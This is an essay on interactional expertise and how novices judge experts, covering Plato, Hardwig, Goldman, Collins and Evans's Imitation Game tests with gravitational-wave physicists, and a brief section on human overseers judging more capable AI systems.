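# Interactional expertise and how novices judge experts they cannot match

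## The problem of judging someone who knows more than you

Interactional expertise is the ability to speak the technical language of a field fluently, and to follow and assess what its members say, without being able to do their work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans named it in the early 2000s, after Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. Philosophers have worked on the related problem of how someone with no training in a subject can reasonably decide which expert to believe. Both literatures deal with upward judgement, which means judging someone who knows more about the subject than you do. In everyday marking and inspecting, the judge usually knows more and could have done the work, as when a teacher corrects a pupil's sum or a joiner checks an apprentice's joint. It is much less clear what a judge without that advantage can rely on.

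Plato raises this problem in *Charmides*. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is and who has it, and Socrates asks whether a man with only that knowledge could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Such a man might see that the doctor has some science. But what makes a science medicine is its subject, health and disease, so an examiner has to judge whether what the doctor says about them is true and what he does about them is right. Nobody can do that without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can expose a false doctor, and that craftsmen in general can recognize only others in their own craft.

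Socrates limits this conclusion to the case where temperance is *only* a science of science and includes no medicine. He also considers just one way of testing a doctor, checking whether the doctor's medicine is sound, and in this passage he does not consider asking former patients whether they recovered. In a city where people could detect false claims to knowledge, he says, no sham pilot, doctor or general would go undetected, and the citizens would be healthier and safer at sea and in war.

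### Blind trust, and reasons for it

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins by noting that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He analyzes such cases as ones in which a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some claim. B has not carried out the inquiry behind the claim and is not competent to. B cannot weigh A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig himself, after a losing struggle with freshman calculus, doubts that any amount of effort would give him the evidence for relativity. He still thinks B's belief is rational, because B can have good reasons to think that A has done the necessary work.

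The difficulty returns when a layperson tries to check up on A. Hardwig says that a layperson who asks the right questions may catch a few obvious quacks, but someone who suspects their doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. This is very nearly Socrates' conclusion. Asking other physicians only adds another expert to the chain of people the layperson relies on. The layperson can raise an objection, but only people with A's training can say whether it is a good one, and the layperson may have to accept that it fails even while it still seems sound. Hardwig advises patients with conflicting medical opinions not to make their own diagnosis, even after reading up a little on the problem.

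Scientists are in the same position for much of their working lives, because an expert in one part of a field is a layperson in most of the others. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists who could not have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

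In a second paper, in 1991, Hardwig described this kind of reliance as blind. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, takes this to mean only that the layperson typically does not know the expert's evidence, and often could not. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, which set the terms for most later philosophical work on the question, takes it to mean that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert at all. Goldman also notes that Hardwig first writes "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualifier.

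In reply, Goldman separates two sets of reasons. The expert has reasons, R, for the conclusion. The novice usually lacks some or all of R, is poorly equipped to judge how strongly R supports the conclusion, and has not heard of most of the objections to it or the answers to them. But the novice may have different reasons, R*, for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other is in this situation. The juror did not see the crime and has no useful opinion about it, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman claims only that it seems possible for novices to have such reasons, not that they always do or that the reasons come easily.

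This contradicts Hardwig less than it seems to. "Good reasons to believe that A has good reasons" is his own formula, and in 1985 he had already called beliefs held on that basis rationally justified. He and Goldman differ on how much a novice can find out about experts who disagree. Hardwig grants that a layperson may then have no way to choose except to defer to the highest-ranked experts. In his view, if the best experts themselves disagree, the layperson must suspend belief or choose on some nonrational basis. Goldman thinks there is often something the novice can investigate.

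A further dispute concerns what R* is worth. Hardwig holds that the layperson's reasons are evidence about the expert and not evidence for the claim. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, answers that good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe something simply is evidence for it. Moretti gives the point a probabilistic form. Let P be a claim in natural science or mathematics, E the fact that an expert has asserted P, and K the proposition that the expert has good evidence for P. Hearing E makes K more probable. K makes P more probable. And for someone who already knows whether K is true, hearing E as well does not make P any less probable. Given those three conditions, a theorem by Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche yields

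Pr(P | E) > Pr(P),

that is, the expert's assertion raises the probability of the claim itself.

The theorem guarantees a rise but not its size, which depends on the listener, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true if the speaker has good evidence for it and 50% likely if not, and that the speaker's word matters only as a sign of such evidence. A patient who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the speaker has good evidence should consider the claim 58% likely. If the patient hears the claim from someone they can recognise as a competent surgeon, and the 20% rises to 80%, the claim becomes 82% likely. If the patient cannot tell surgeons from confident pretenders, and the 20% rises only to 30%, the claim becomes only 62% likely. Almassi and Moretti seem to be right that testimony is evidence, but how much evidence it gives a particular listener still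 depends on Socrates' question of whether that listener can recognise people who know what they are talking about.

*Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, by Miller and Freiman, summarises an argument Miller made in 2015 that supports Hardwig on this point. The argument uses cases in which scientists announce discoveries based on defective evidence. To a colleague who hears the announcement, such a case can look just like one in which the evidence is sound. The colleague has the same R* in both cases, and whether the evidence is sound depends on someone else. R* can still be useful even if it sometimes misleads, but a listener can do everything right and still be wrong, with nothing in their own evidence to warn them.

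One response is to rely on experts without trusting them. *Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025) makes this distinction: to trust a speaker is to proceed as if they have good reasons for what they say, while to rely on a speaker is to proceed as if they are able to give good reasons and are trying to. A lost hiker relies on an unsure stranger by walking the way the stranger pointed and asking again at the next opportunity. Machery discusses only scientists' dealings with one another, but anyone who can ask again can take the hiker's attitude. Novices must still judge people, because on Machery's account reliance is justified only when it rests on genuine signs of competence and intention.

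### Judging the content and judging the source

A person can decide whether to accept what an expert says by judging either the content or the source. Judging the content means following the steps of the argument, checking whatever premises one can, and accepting or rejecting the conclusion on that basis. Judging the source means asking whether the expert is likely to be right, given their training, their past results, what they stand to gain and what their colleagues think of them. The psychology paper *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* draws the same contrast between asking "what is true" and asking "whom to believe".

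Socrates thought a doctor could be judged only on the content of what he says, so he concluded that only doctors could do the judging. Goldman relies mostly on judging the experts themselves, using five kinds of evidence that range from how they argue to their track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks philosophers had good reason to prefer this approach. To settle a dispute between experts on its content, an outsider would need to acquire much of their expertise, and nobody has time to do that in more than a few fields. But Levy doubts that judging the experts themselves avoids the difficulty. He argues that applying Goldman's tests well also takes expertise in the field, so a novice would still have to assess the subject matter.

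Levy also concedes in a footnote that deciding between two answers that experts have already worked out arguably takes less expertise than producing an answer from scratch. The person deciding can build on whatever the two sides agree about, including which considerations are central. If this is right, someone may be competent enough to judge some of the work without being competent enough to do it.

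### The patient, the journalist and the surgeon

Consider a patient with a leaking heart valve. One surgeon wants to repair the valve and another wants to replace it.

The patient is a novice in Goldman's sense, someone who either has no opinions about the subject or is not confident enough in them to use them to settle a dispute between experts. The patient can find out how many of these operations each surgeon does in a year, and can notice that one surgeon was impatient with questions, but neither fact is direct evidence about valves.

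The surgeons have what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field. A good part of that ability is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and which people pick up by spending time among those who have it. A textbook that describes how to place a stitch in valve tissue still cannot convey everything a surgeon means by saying that the tissue "won't hold", or when colleagues would agree.

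A journalist may have covered heart surgery for twenty years, attended the conferences and argued with surgeons, without ever having operated. If the journalist can talk about valves with surgeons as they talk among themselves, the journalist is an interactional expert, but the years of reporting do not guarantee this fluency. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, holds that it comes from immersion in a community's conversation, and that someone who only reads the professional journals will miss what the community knows about them, such as which papers its members ignore. Collins also holds that practitioners need the same fluency to learn their craft, so surgeons have it too. Here, "interactional expert" means an outsider who has the fluency but cannot do the work.

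Unlike the patient, the journalist may recognise the reasoning in the case for repair, know the usual objection, and notice that the surgeon has not dealt with it. The journalist is then using both routes at once, following the content part of the way and treating the unanswered objection as a small piece of evidence about the surgeon. It is harder to say whether this evidence is good, because the objection may not apply to this patient, for a reason any surgeon would see and think too obvious to mention.

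Goldman's analysis leaves out the journalist. He acknowledges that expertise and novicehood come in degrees, and that a novice might train and become an expert, but he assumes that limits of time, cost or ability keep his novices as they are. That restriction was sensible for his question, but it leaves open how upward judgement changes when the judge has learned a fair amount and still knows far less than the expert.

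### The question for people who oversee AI systems

AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for it could not have produced themselves. An overseer is a person who must approve, reject or grade what an AI system proposes. When the system is far ahead in the subject, the overseer is in much the same position as the patient with the surgeons. Researchers have devised several methods to help, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Another proposal is to teach overseers enough of the subject to assess what they are shown, without trying to bring them up to the system's level.

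The idea looks promising because people already work this way. Collins points out that managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies without making day-to-day technical contributions to the field, and that peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact technique they are reviewing. But the idea might fail for a plan that no human could have produced. Collins says this competence takes long immersion among people who do the work, and for such a plan there may be nobody to learn from. Someone who has read a little might also overrule a better judgement than their own, which is the danger behind Hardwig's advice to the patient.

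## What interactional expertise is and how people acquire it

Collins and Evans rank knowledge about a specialism in five levels. The lowest is what they call beer-mat knowledge, an isolated fact that would fit on a coaster. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a page of notes on their scheme, gives the example of someone who knows how a bishop moves but is not yet a chess player. The second level is popular understanding, a grasp of what a field's ideas mean that is good enough for settled science but not for questions specialists are still arguing about. The third is primary source knowledge, which people get by reading the field's own papers. The fourth is interactional expertise, and the fifth is contributory expertise.

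The biggest step in Collins and Evans's ranking of expertise is from reading a field's papers to talking with the people who write them. Anyone with a general education and a good library can read the professional journals, and needs only the tacit knowledge that most adults in their society already have. The top two levels, interactional and contributory expertise, require the tacit knowledge of the specialism itself, which Collins and Evans think people cannot acquire by reading more.

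One reason for thinking so comes from a study of scientists trying to build a new kind of laser, which Collins published in 1974. The scientists had detailed published instructions, but as Collins recalls in *Interactional Imogen* (2020), nobody got the laser working without spending time with someone who had already built one.

Another case bears more directly on assessing the work than on doing it. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber, who had long before claimed to have detected gravitational waves, co-wrote a paper in a physics journal linking those claimed detections to bursts of gamma rays. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reports that gravitational-wave physicists ignored the paper. Someone who knew the field only from its journals could not have known this.

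Insiders can write down only some of this knowledge. Collins has published the story of Weber's paper, so anyone can now learn about it from a book. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) draws on Collins's distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is merely unwritten, and people could state it if they had a reason to. Some is bodily skill. Some belongs to a group, and a person can get it only by taking part in the group's life. The verdict on a single paper is of the first kind, but nobody could list which of next year's papers specialists will take seriously, because the specialists have not yet decided.

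### Learning about a practice from talk alone

Collins and Evans take from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch the idea that a group's concepts and practices make sense only together. In Winch's example, surgeons scrub before they operate because they believe in germs, and the concept of a germ would lose its point if they went back to working in dirty, bloodied waistcoats. Collins accepts this for the group but denies that it holds for each person in it, since someone can know what a germ is without ever having scrubbed for an operation.

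According to what Collins and Evans call the separation principle, a community needs both practice and language to form its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through language alone. By "understanding" they mean something a person can show in conversation or by answering questions. On this view, a person could learn to talk about cycling as cyclists do by talking with them, though nobody learns to ride a bicycle that way.

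The principle seems less strange when applied to the specialists themselves. A physicist who designs mirrors for a detector may never analyse its data, but has to understand the data analysts well enough to coordinate with them. Each member of the field practises one or two specialities and learns about the rest mainly by talking. An outsider who only talks therefore lacks the one or two practical skills that a given member has, but neither of them has the others. Collins thinks that large technical projects would be impossible if people could understand only what they had done themselves.

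Collins and Evans propose what they call the strong interactional hypothesis, that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become as fluent as a practitioner, so that no test of language alone could tell the two apart. They offer it as a bold conjecture in Karl Popper's sense, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence to provoke attempts to refute it. They say that they did not really believe it in 2007, when they began testing blind people to find where it failed, and that they were surprised not to find the limit. They now think it needs modifying for some conditions present from birth that affect early brain development.

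The hypothesis is hard to confirm or refute. Someone who fails the test may not have had enough immersion, and someone who passes may have learned partly from watching or joining in. It is also unclear what passing would prove. Collins claims that fluent outsiders can make practical judgements as good as a practitioner's, but he defines "the same practical judgements" as answers that a questioner cannot tell from a practitioner's. Sounding right to an insider is good evidence of understanding, but it may not show that someone can judge well in a new situation, and Collins's definition partly assumes that it does.

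### Does understanding need a body?

The principle grew out of an argument about computers. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a paper that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not do simple physical tasks, but according to Sacks she was completely fluent in speech. Lenat concluded that a machine without a human body could be fluent too. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but thought computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them.

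Collins thought that Dreyfus had failed to distinguish the group from the individual. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but that an individual can learn it from them without having such a body. For example, a community in which nobody could sit would have no concept of a chair, but a person who cannot sit knows what a chair is if they live among people who can.

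Dreyfus never accepted this. According to Collins, Dreyfus was driven to hold that no sports coach could be any good without having played the sport at the highest level. The philosopher Evan Selinger objected on different grounds. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) accused Collins of misunderstanding embodiment, and Selinger argued that Madeleine had a good deal of body, including a sense of front and back. In a four-part exchange with Collins and Dreyfus in 2007, Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that his approach proved less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but maintained that Selinger's argument still required only a vestigial body. Dreyfus replied that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

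By 2020 Collins had conceded more. He now distinguished the body of an individual, the typical body of a species, and a "generalised" body that has senses and can tell up from down. Madeleine lacked an able individual body, but she had the generalised body and a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies. Her case therefore could not show that a computer with neither would do as well. Collins also withdrew an old thought experiment in which a lion cub with the potential for conversation grows up among people and learns to talk about chairs, pointing out that cats and dogs grow up in human homes without learning to talk.

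These concessions matter much more for machines than for a sociologist among physicists. Everyone in the dispute has a human brain and a generalised body, including the coach who never played, so these cannot explain why one person would understand a sport and another would not. Selinger also suggested that people extrapolate from things they have done to things they have not. Collins answered that, without a stated limit on extrapolation, having practised anything would be enough to understand everything. That leaves Dreyfus's claim that understanding a practice requires taking part in it. Madeleine's case is only weak evidence against that claim, because Sacks was not testing it, and Collins and Evans themselves say that his account is not a reliable source for their purpose. The division of labour is better evidence, because specialists do manage to work with colleagues whose jobs they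 have never done.

### An argument about noise

A heated argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, is the clearest example of interactional expertise in use. LIGO was building gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. The detectors use laser light to measure tiny changes in the lengths of their arms, and noise is anything that disturbs this measurement. The physicists had a prototype with 40-metre arms, but Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought they did not yet understand noise well enough to go ahead with the big machines, which cost about $100 million. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

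Barish had an answer that looked decisive. The prototype was already sensitive to displacements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. The figure he gave for LIGO was 10⁻²¹, a hundred times smaller, but LIGO's arms would also be a hundred times longer, and a gravitational wave changes the length of a longer arm by proportionately more:

4,000 ÷ 40 = 100, and 10⁻¹⁹ ÷ 100 = 10⁻²¹.

If the physicists could keep the noise in the large machine down to the level they had already reached in the small one, the extra length would provide the rest of the improvement they needed. Barish said an unknown source of noise might account for a factor of two, but not a factor of 20.

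Collins interrupts the annotated transcript here to address his readers. He tells them that if they have understood the technical parts of his book, they should have been able to follow Barish, and he invites them to work out what he should say next. If they cannot, they have less interactional expertise than he has, even if his clear explanations have made them feel that they know as much.

Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", meaning that mirrors returned escaping light to the instrument. Barish said it had not. Collins asked why LIGO would need power recycling if it differed from the prototype only in length. Barish explained that the longer machine needed more light, because light arrives as separate photons and too few of them make the measurement noisy. So LIGO would have to run in a configuration that the prototype team had not fully explored. Collins asked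 whether some noise might depend on the configuration, and Barish said, "Of course." But he would not call it fundamental noise. He called it technical noise, which he said was boring and hard work to deal with, and he said the prototype team had not been very good at dealing with it. When Collins reported a previous director's claim that unexpected noise appeared whenever the configuration changed, Barish classed that as technical too.

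Barish's argument from length works only if the two machines don't differ in any other way that matters. A careful reader who knew no physics might have thought to ask whether they did, but could not have named power recycling or seen from Barish's reply that there was a further question to ask about new noise. Even a clear explanation contains only what its author chose to include, so readers could follow every step of Barish's reasoning and be convinced without seeing what it left out.

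The exchange does not show that Collins was right about the noise. The dispute came to depend on whether the remaining problems were technical or fundamental, and Collins later wrote that Barish had to take responsibility for that judgement, while "nothing turns on what I think". Collins drew his objections from Spero's doubts and an earlier director's experience, but knowing what insiders who disagreed with the director would say was part of what he had learned from years of conversation. The exchange is still a single conversation, and Collins himself wrote the commentary on it.

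### Acquiring the language and losing it

Collins had been in contact with gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, but his intense immersion began in the mid-1990s and lasted about ten years. He says that he then went to most of the field's conferences around the world and continually emailed friends and acquaintances in it. In the late 1990s he found himself talking physics with them much as they talked to one another.

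Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, summarise the stages that Collins and Evans describe. A newcomer progresses from interview questions to discussion and eventually to fluid conversation. Practitioners become willing to talk about how they do their work and to consider the newcomer's criticisms. Later they become interested in what the newcomer knows, because someone who talks to everyone can tell them what others in the field are thinking and doing.

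People can fail to acquire interactional expertise for several reasons. Some practices have hardly any language to learn. Soldiers, for instance, seem reluctant to describe the front line to people who have not been there. Some groups, such as criminal gangs and the very rich, have little to gain by letting an outsider listen. The outsider may also lack the ability. Collins reports that he also tried immersing himself in the theory of amorphous semiconductors but could not understand it. He considers seeing the work, taking some part in it, and having plenty of time and money helpful but not necessary.

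Someone who has acquired the language may later lose it. Collins and Evans describe interactional expertise as parasitical on practitioners, because a person's command of the language would fade or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. In 2015 they presented this as an idea that still needed testing. The language itself also depends on practitioners. Interactional experts with only each other to talk to could not have developed the language of gravitational-wave physics, because there would have been no practice to talk about. If this is right, nobody can become an interactional expert in work that no community does and discusses.

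### How strict should the standard be?

Plaisance and Kennedy think that Collins and Evans have made their concept too narrow by tying it to the Imitation Game, a test in which judges try to tell a practitioner from someone pretending to be one. They point to the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and got changes made to drug trials. The activists argued that it made little sense to make dying patients with no effective alternative wait for an experimental drug until researchers had shown it to be safe. Plaisance and Kennedy doubt that the activists could have passed as medical researchers, since they talked differently and openly criticized the medical establishment. Yet the activists were useful because their point of view was different. Plaisance and Kennedy would return to an early definition from 2002, under which an interactional expert is someone who can "interact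 interestingly" with practitioners.

Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the test. Even when Collins passed as a physicist, the organisers had to ban mathematical questions and edit the answers to remove signs of personal style. They object more strongly to the looser definition because they fear it would include people with strong views and a large stake but no real knowledge of the field. Their example is the parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. Many were deeply engaged with the question, but they had not spent time among the relevant scientists and could not tell a credible paper from a cranky one. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) add that ordinary citizens rarely bring interactional expertise to a technical decision. The Cumbrian sheep farmers who dealt with fallout from Chernobyl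 could contribute because they knew about sheep farming, which is a contributory expertise in its own right.

Plaisance and Kennedy agree with Collins and Evans that interactional experts should speak the language and have learned it by immersion. But as Collins and Evans point out, they give no way to tell who has done so, and campaigners who never learned it this way often believe they did. Collins and Evans suggest asking how long the person has spent talking with the core specialists, and whether the person can tell credible publications from others without having it explained. Those questions seem more useful than the looser definition, although only someone who already knows which publications are credible can answer the second. Plaisance and Kennedy's complaint about the test has some basis, since Collins was still using it in 2020 as his practical definition of understanding.

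In a 2014 paper, Mads Goddiksen questioned whether immersion is necessary. Science students learn much of a field's language in classrooms, often from teaching assistants who are not leading researchers, and Goddiksen saw no reason in principle why people could not gain "basic" interactional expertise from primary sources alone. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte defend Collins and Evans against this. They agree that a learner can pick up standard techniques without meeting the top people in a field, and that a limited command of the language may be useful. But they say that such a learner will often misjudge which papers matter and which are out of date. They suggest that in gravitational-wave physics, Collins would be more likely than a partly socialised graduate student to recognise a relevant problem, though perhaps not a relevant solution. Collins and Evans add that the science taught in classrooms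 differs from research at the frontier.

Part of this dispute is about a word. If interactional expertise means what people get through immersion, then reading cannot produce it, and Goddiksen's "basic" kind needs another name. *Developing a Theoretical Scaffolding for Interactional Competence* proposes "interactional competence". It argues that humanities scholars who join laboratories to talk with scientists about their research should aim to be conversational and knowledgeable rather than expert. That term describes most people's situation better, since few outsiders will ever spend ten years in a field, but it does not settle how far anyone can rely on judgements made at that level.

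Rodrigo Ribeiro, who wrote his doctorate under Collins and Evans and later worked with Dreyfus, challenged the idea from the opposite direction. In 2016, he and Lima argued that understanding depends on the type of immersion a person has had. They distinguished talk alone, talk combined with seeing the work up close, and doing the work. They said there was not a single example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone, and Collins himself had visited the detector sites.

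In their reply, *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), Collins and Evans accept that seeing the work helps and that anyone doing fieldwork would want to see it, but they doubt that seeing it is necessary. A visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, long insulated tubes and screens full of displays, most of which Collins says he does not understand. He benefited from going mainly because it brought him near the people he needed to talk to.

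They also describe a visit that Collins made to TAMA, a smaller detector in Tokyo, which had unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the beam tube. His host told him that this was wrong, because someone could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager. Sanders had believed the stray-light explanation, but he changed his mind. Sanders had not shaken the tube himself, and Collins cannot remember whether he had done so during his visit.

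The story shows that a description can sometimes replace seeing, but not that someone could learn a whole field that way, because Sanders was an experienced manager of physics projects who already knew why shaking the tube would matter. Collins and Evans admit that expertise from talk alone is very hard to demonstrate, since almost everyone who talks to practitioners also gets to watch them. Their best evidence comes from people who lost their sight in early childhood and have lived among the sighted ever since.

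## Imitation Game tests of whether outsiders can talk and mark like practitioners

The Imitation Game comes from a parlour game in which a judge sent written questions to hidden men and women who pretended to be each other. Alan Turing adapted it in 1950 to test whether a computer could think. Collins and Evans returned to human players and used the game to test interactional expertise. Their tests included blind people answering as if they could see, and Collins answering as if he were a physicist.

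### How the game works

*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes the three-player version that Collins and Evans used in their 2014 study of blind people. A judge types questions to two hidden players. The non-pretender belongs to the same group as the judge and answers truthfully, while the pretender is an outsider who answers as if they belonged. The players sit apart and do not know who the others are. Judges make up their own questions, usually six to eight, and see both answers to each question together. They then say which player is which, how confident they are, and why.

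Researchers turn these verdicts into an identification ratio. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, follow the usual practice. They ask judges to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 and count any verdict with a rating of 1 as undecided. The ratio is then

(correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided).

If six of ten judges were right, two were wrong and two were undecided, the ratio would be (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. It would be 1 if every judge were right, and about 0 if they did no better than chance.

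A ratio near 0 means little by itself, because judges who ask poor questions will not catch anybody. Collins and Evans therefore compare two conditions. In the "chance" condition, the pretenders have spent years in conversation with the group, and judges should do no better than chance. In the "identify" condition, the pretenders have had little contact with the group, and judges should be able to spot them. If judges catch only the pretenders with little contact, their questions were at least good enough to expose ignorance.

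Judges can normally ask about anything, but the tests on Collins had tighter rules, including the ban on mathematics. The judges received a finished set of answers with the names disguised, so they could not ask about a respondent's training or follow up a weak reply.

### Colour, pitch and sight

The first experiments used colour-blind people. In the Scientific American interview *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins explains that they have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. If talk is enough, they should be able to answer like people with normal colour vision, and Collins says they could, even when the questioner had normal colour vision and knew what the game was about.

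Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, was a useful contrast because few people have it and most of us have spent little time listening to them discuss what they hear. Someone without the ability should therefore give themselves away when pretending to have it. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) concluded that judges could not tell people who were well socialised in a group's language from people who also had the practical experience, but could pick out people who were not well socialised in it.

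The 2014 study tested blind people pretending to be sighted before sighted judges, and sighted people pretending to be blind before blind judges. The blind pretenders did much better. Collins and Evans's explanation is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people seldom hear blind people talk about being blind. This is better evidence than the colour-blind result alone, because the sighted pretenders' poorer results show that the game is not simply easy to pass. But it doesn't isolate the effect of talk, since blind people also touch things and move about among them.

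Arsal and colleagues point out several features of the 2014 study that make its results harder to interpret. Some judges presumably asked more searching questions than others. Some people played more than one role and could have used what they learned as non-pretenders when they judged. The analysis also treated all the results as independent, although one person could have produced several, which can make a finding look more certain than it is. Arsal and colleagues say they are adapting the game for cognitive research, not repairing it, but these would be problems for sociologists too.

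In Arsal and colleagues' version, blind and sighted volunteers described what they think about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. New judges then read the transcripts one at a time. The judges included blind people, sighted specialists who train blind people to get around, and sighted people who rarely mixed with blind people. Arsal and colleagues used signal-detection theory, which measures how well a judge distinguishes the two kinds of transcript separately from how readily the judge calls people pretenders. They found evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge through immersion in that group. Having everyone answer the same question made the comparison fairer, but it meant judges could not ask their own questions.

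Living in a society for many years does not always seem to be enough to pass as a member of its majority. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier game in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. One possible reason is that people can grow up in a country without spending much time among its majority.

It is also unclear how stable the ratios are. From 2011 to 2016 the European Research Council funded a programme of Imitation Games in several countries. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), an early aim was to find out how many players are needed for the ratio to stay about the same when researchers repeat the game in the same place. The team was still working this out in 2011, so the exact size of any earlier ratio deserves little weight.

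### Seven questions for nine physicists

Collins took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a fellow physicist in the field. Collins (2017), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports that nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven said they could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The usual score, correct identifications minus incorrect ones divided by the number of judges, is (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22.

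Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, quotes three of the questions. One is whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another is whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on an interferometer, the type of detector that LIGO uses, if its end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges. Answering this takes no calculation, but a person has to work out which way each mirror would move and what the instrument would register. Collins told Scientific American that some of the questions were new to him and gave him a fright, but that he found he could work out the answers.

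*Nature* ran the story in July 2006 under a headline about a sociologist fooling physicists, and United Press International's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) likewise said Collins had fooled the judges. Collins objects to this description, saying that he was demonstrating real understanding of the subject and was not bluffing. He had to work out answers to unfamiliar questions, which supports his view because he could not have memorised the replies.

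The result supports a narrower conclusion because all nine judges read the same two sets of answers, one from Collins and one from a single physicist who may have been unusually good or bad at writing short replies. No outsider without Collins's experience took part. The seven undecided judges may have read two equally good sets of answers, or the questions may have been ones that could not distinguish a physicist from a well-read amateur.

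### The 2015 test

Collins set up a more elaborate test in 2015, after several years in which he had gone to no more than about one physics meeting a year. He suspected that his understanding had faded and wanted to see whether the game would reveal it. Sathyaprakash, a physics professor at Cardiff who had helped with questions before, wrote eight new ones. They asked:

1. whether physicists could separate two overlapping signals from identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart;
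2. which sources of noise a detector reduces by being underground and very cold;
3. which telescopes astronomers should use when an alert reaches them a day late;
4. whether a single detector could find the direction and distance of a continuous source;
5. what principle laser detectors share with pulsar timing arrays, which look for gravitational waves in the signals from distant stars;
6. how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies;
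7. what it would mean if detectors ran for five years, through a supernova in our own galaxy and 200 gamma-ray bursts, and found nothing;
8. which of two detector designs with the same range would better measure a pair of merging objects.

The nine respondents were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work on gravitational waves, and Collins himself. The markers received the 72 answers in random order, so that they could not easily build up a picture of any one respondent. They gave an answer 4 if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the writer seemed to understand, 2 if the answer was unconvincing and 1 if the writer seemed not to know the subject. Each respondent's total could range from 8 to 32.

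Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers. So did two social scientists familiar with Collins's work, two who were not, and Collins himself. These are the average totals:

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
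| 3 astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The first column of marks measures how well people talked. The practitioners gave Collins 25, close to the 27 they gave their own colleagues and well above the astronomers' 19. The astronomers averaged 2.4 per answer, not far above "unconvincing". The highest-scoring astronomer told Collins that the answers drew on seminars, papers read for peer review and policy committees, and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. Goddiksen thought people might get a basic form of interactional expertise from reading, and three astronomers are not enough to refute that. But the astronomers did much worse than Collins, a sociologist who had spent years talking with specialists, even though they had physics training and specialists down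 the corridor.

### Marking as a measure of judgement

The other columns measure something closer to upward judgement, because they show whether markers could tell practitioners' answers from everyone else's. A simple measure is how much higher they marked the gravitational-wave physicists than the astronomers. The gap was 8 points (27 − 19) when practitioners did the marking, 4 for the social scientists who knew Collins's work, and 2 for each of the other two groups. Those two groups also gave the social scientists' answers the same mark as the physicists', and gave Collins the highest mark of all. Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool.

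Collins's own gap was 10 points, wider than the practitioners', but this does not mean that he judged better than they did. One person's marks are likely to be more extreme than an average of four people's, and Collins gave everyone but himself lower marks than the practitioners did. Still, he did not know which answers came from which group, and he put the groups in roughly the same order as the practitioners did. He thinks that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one.

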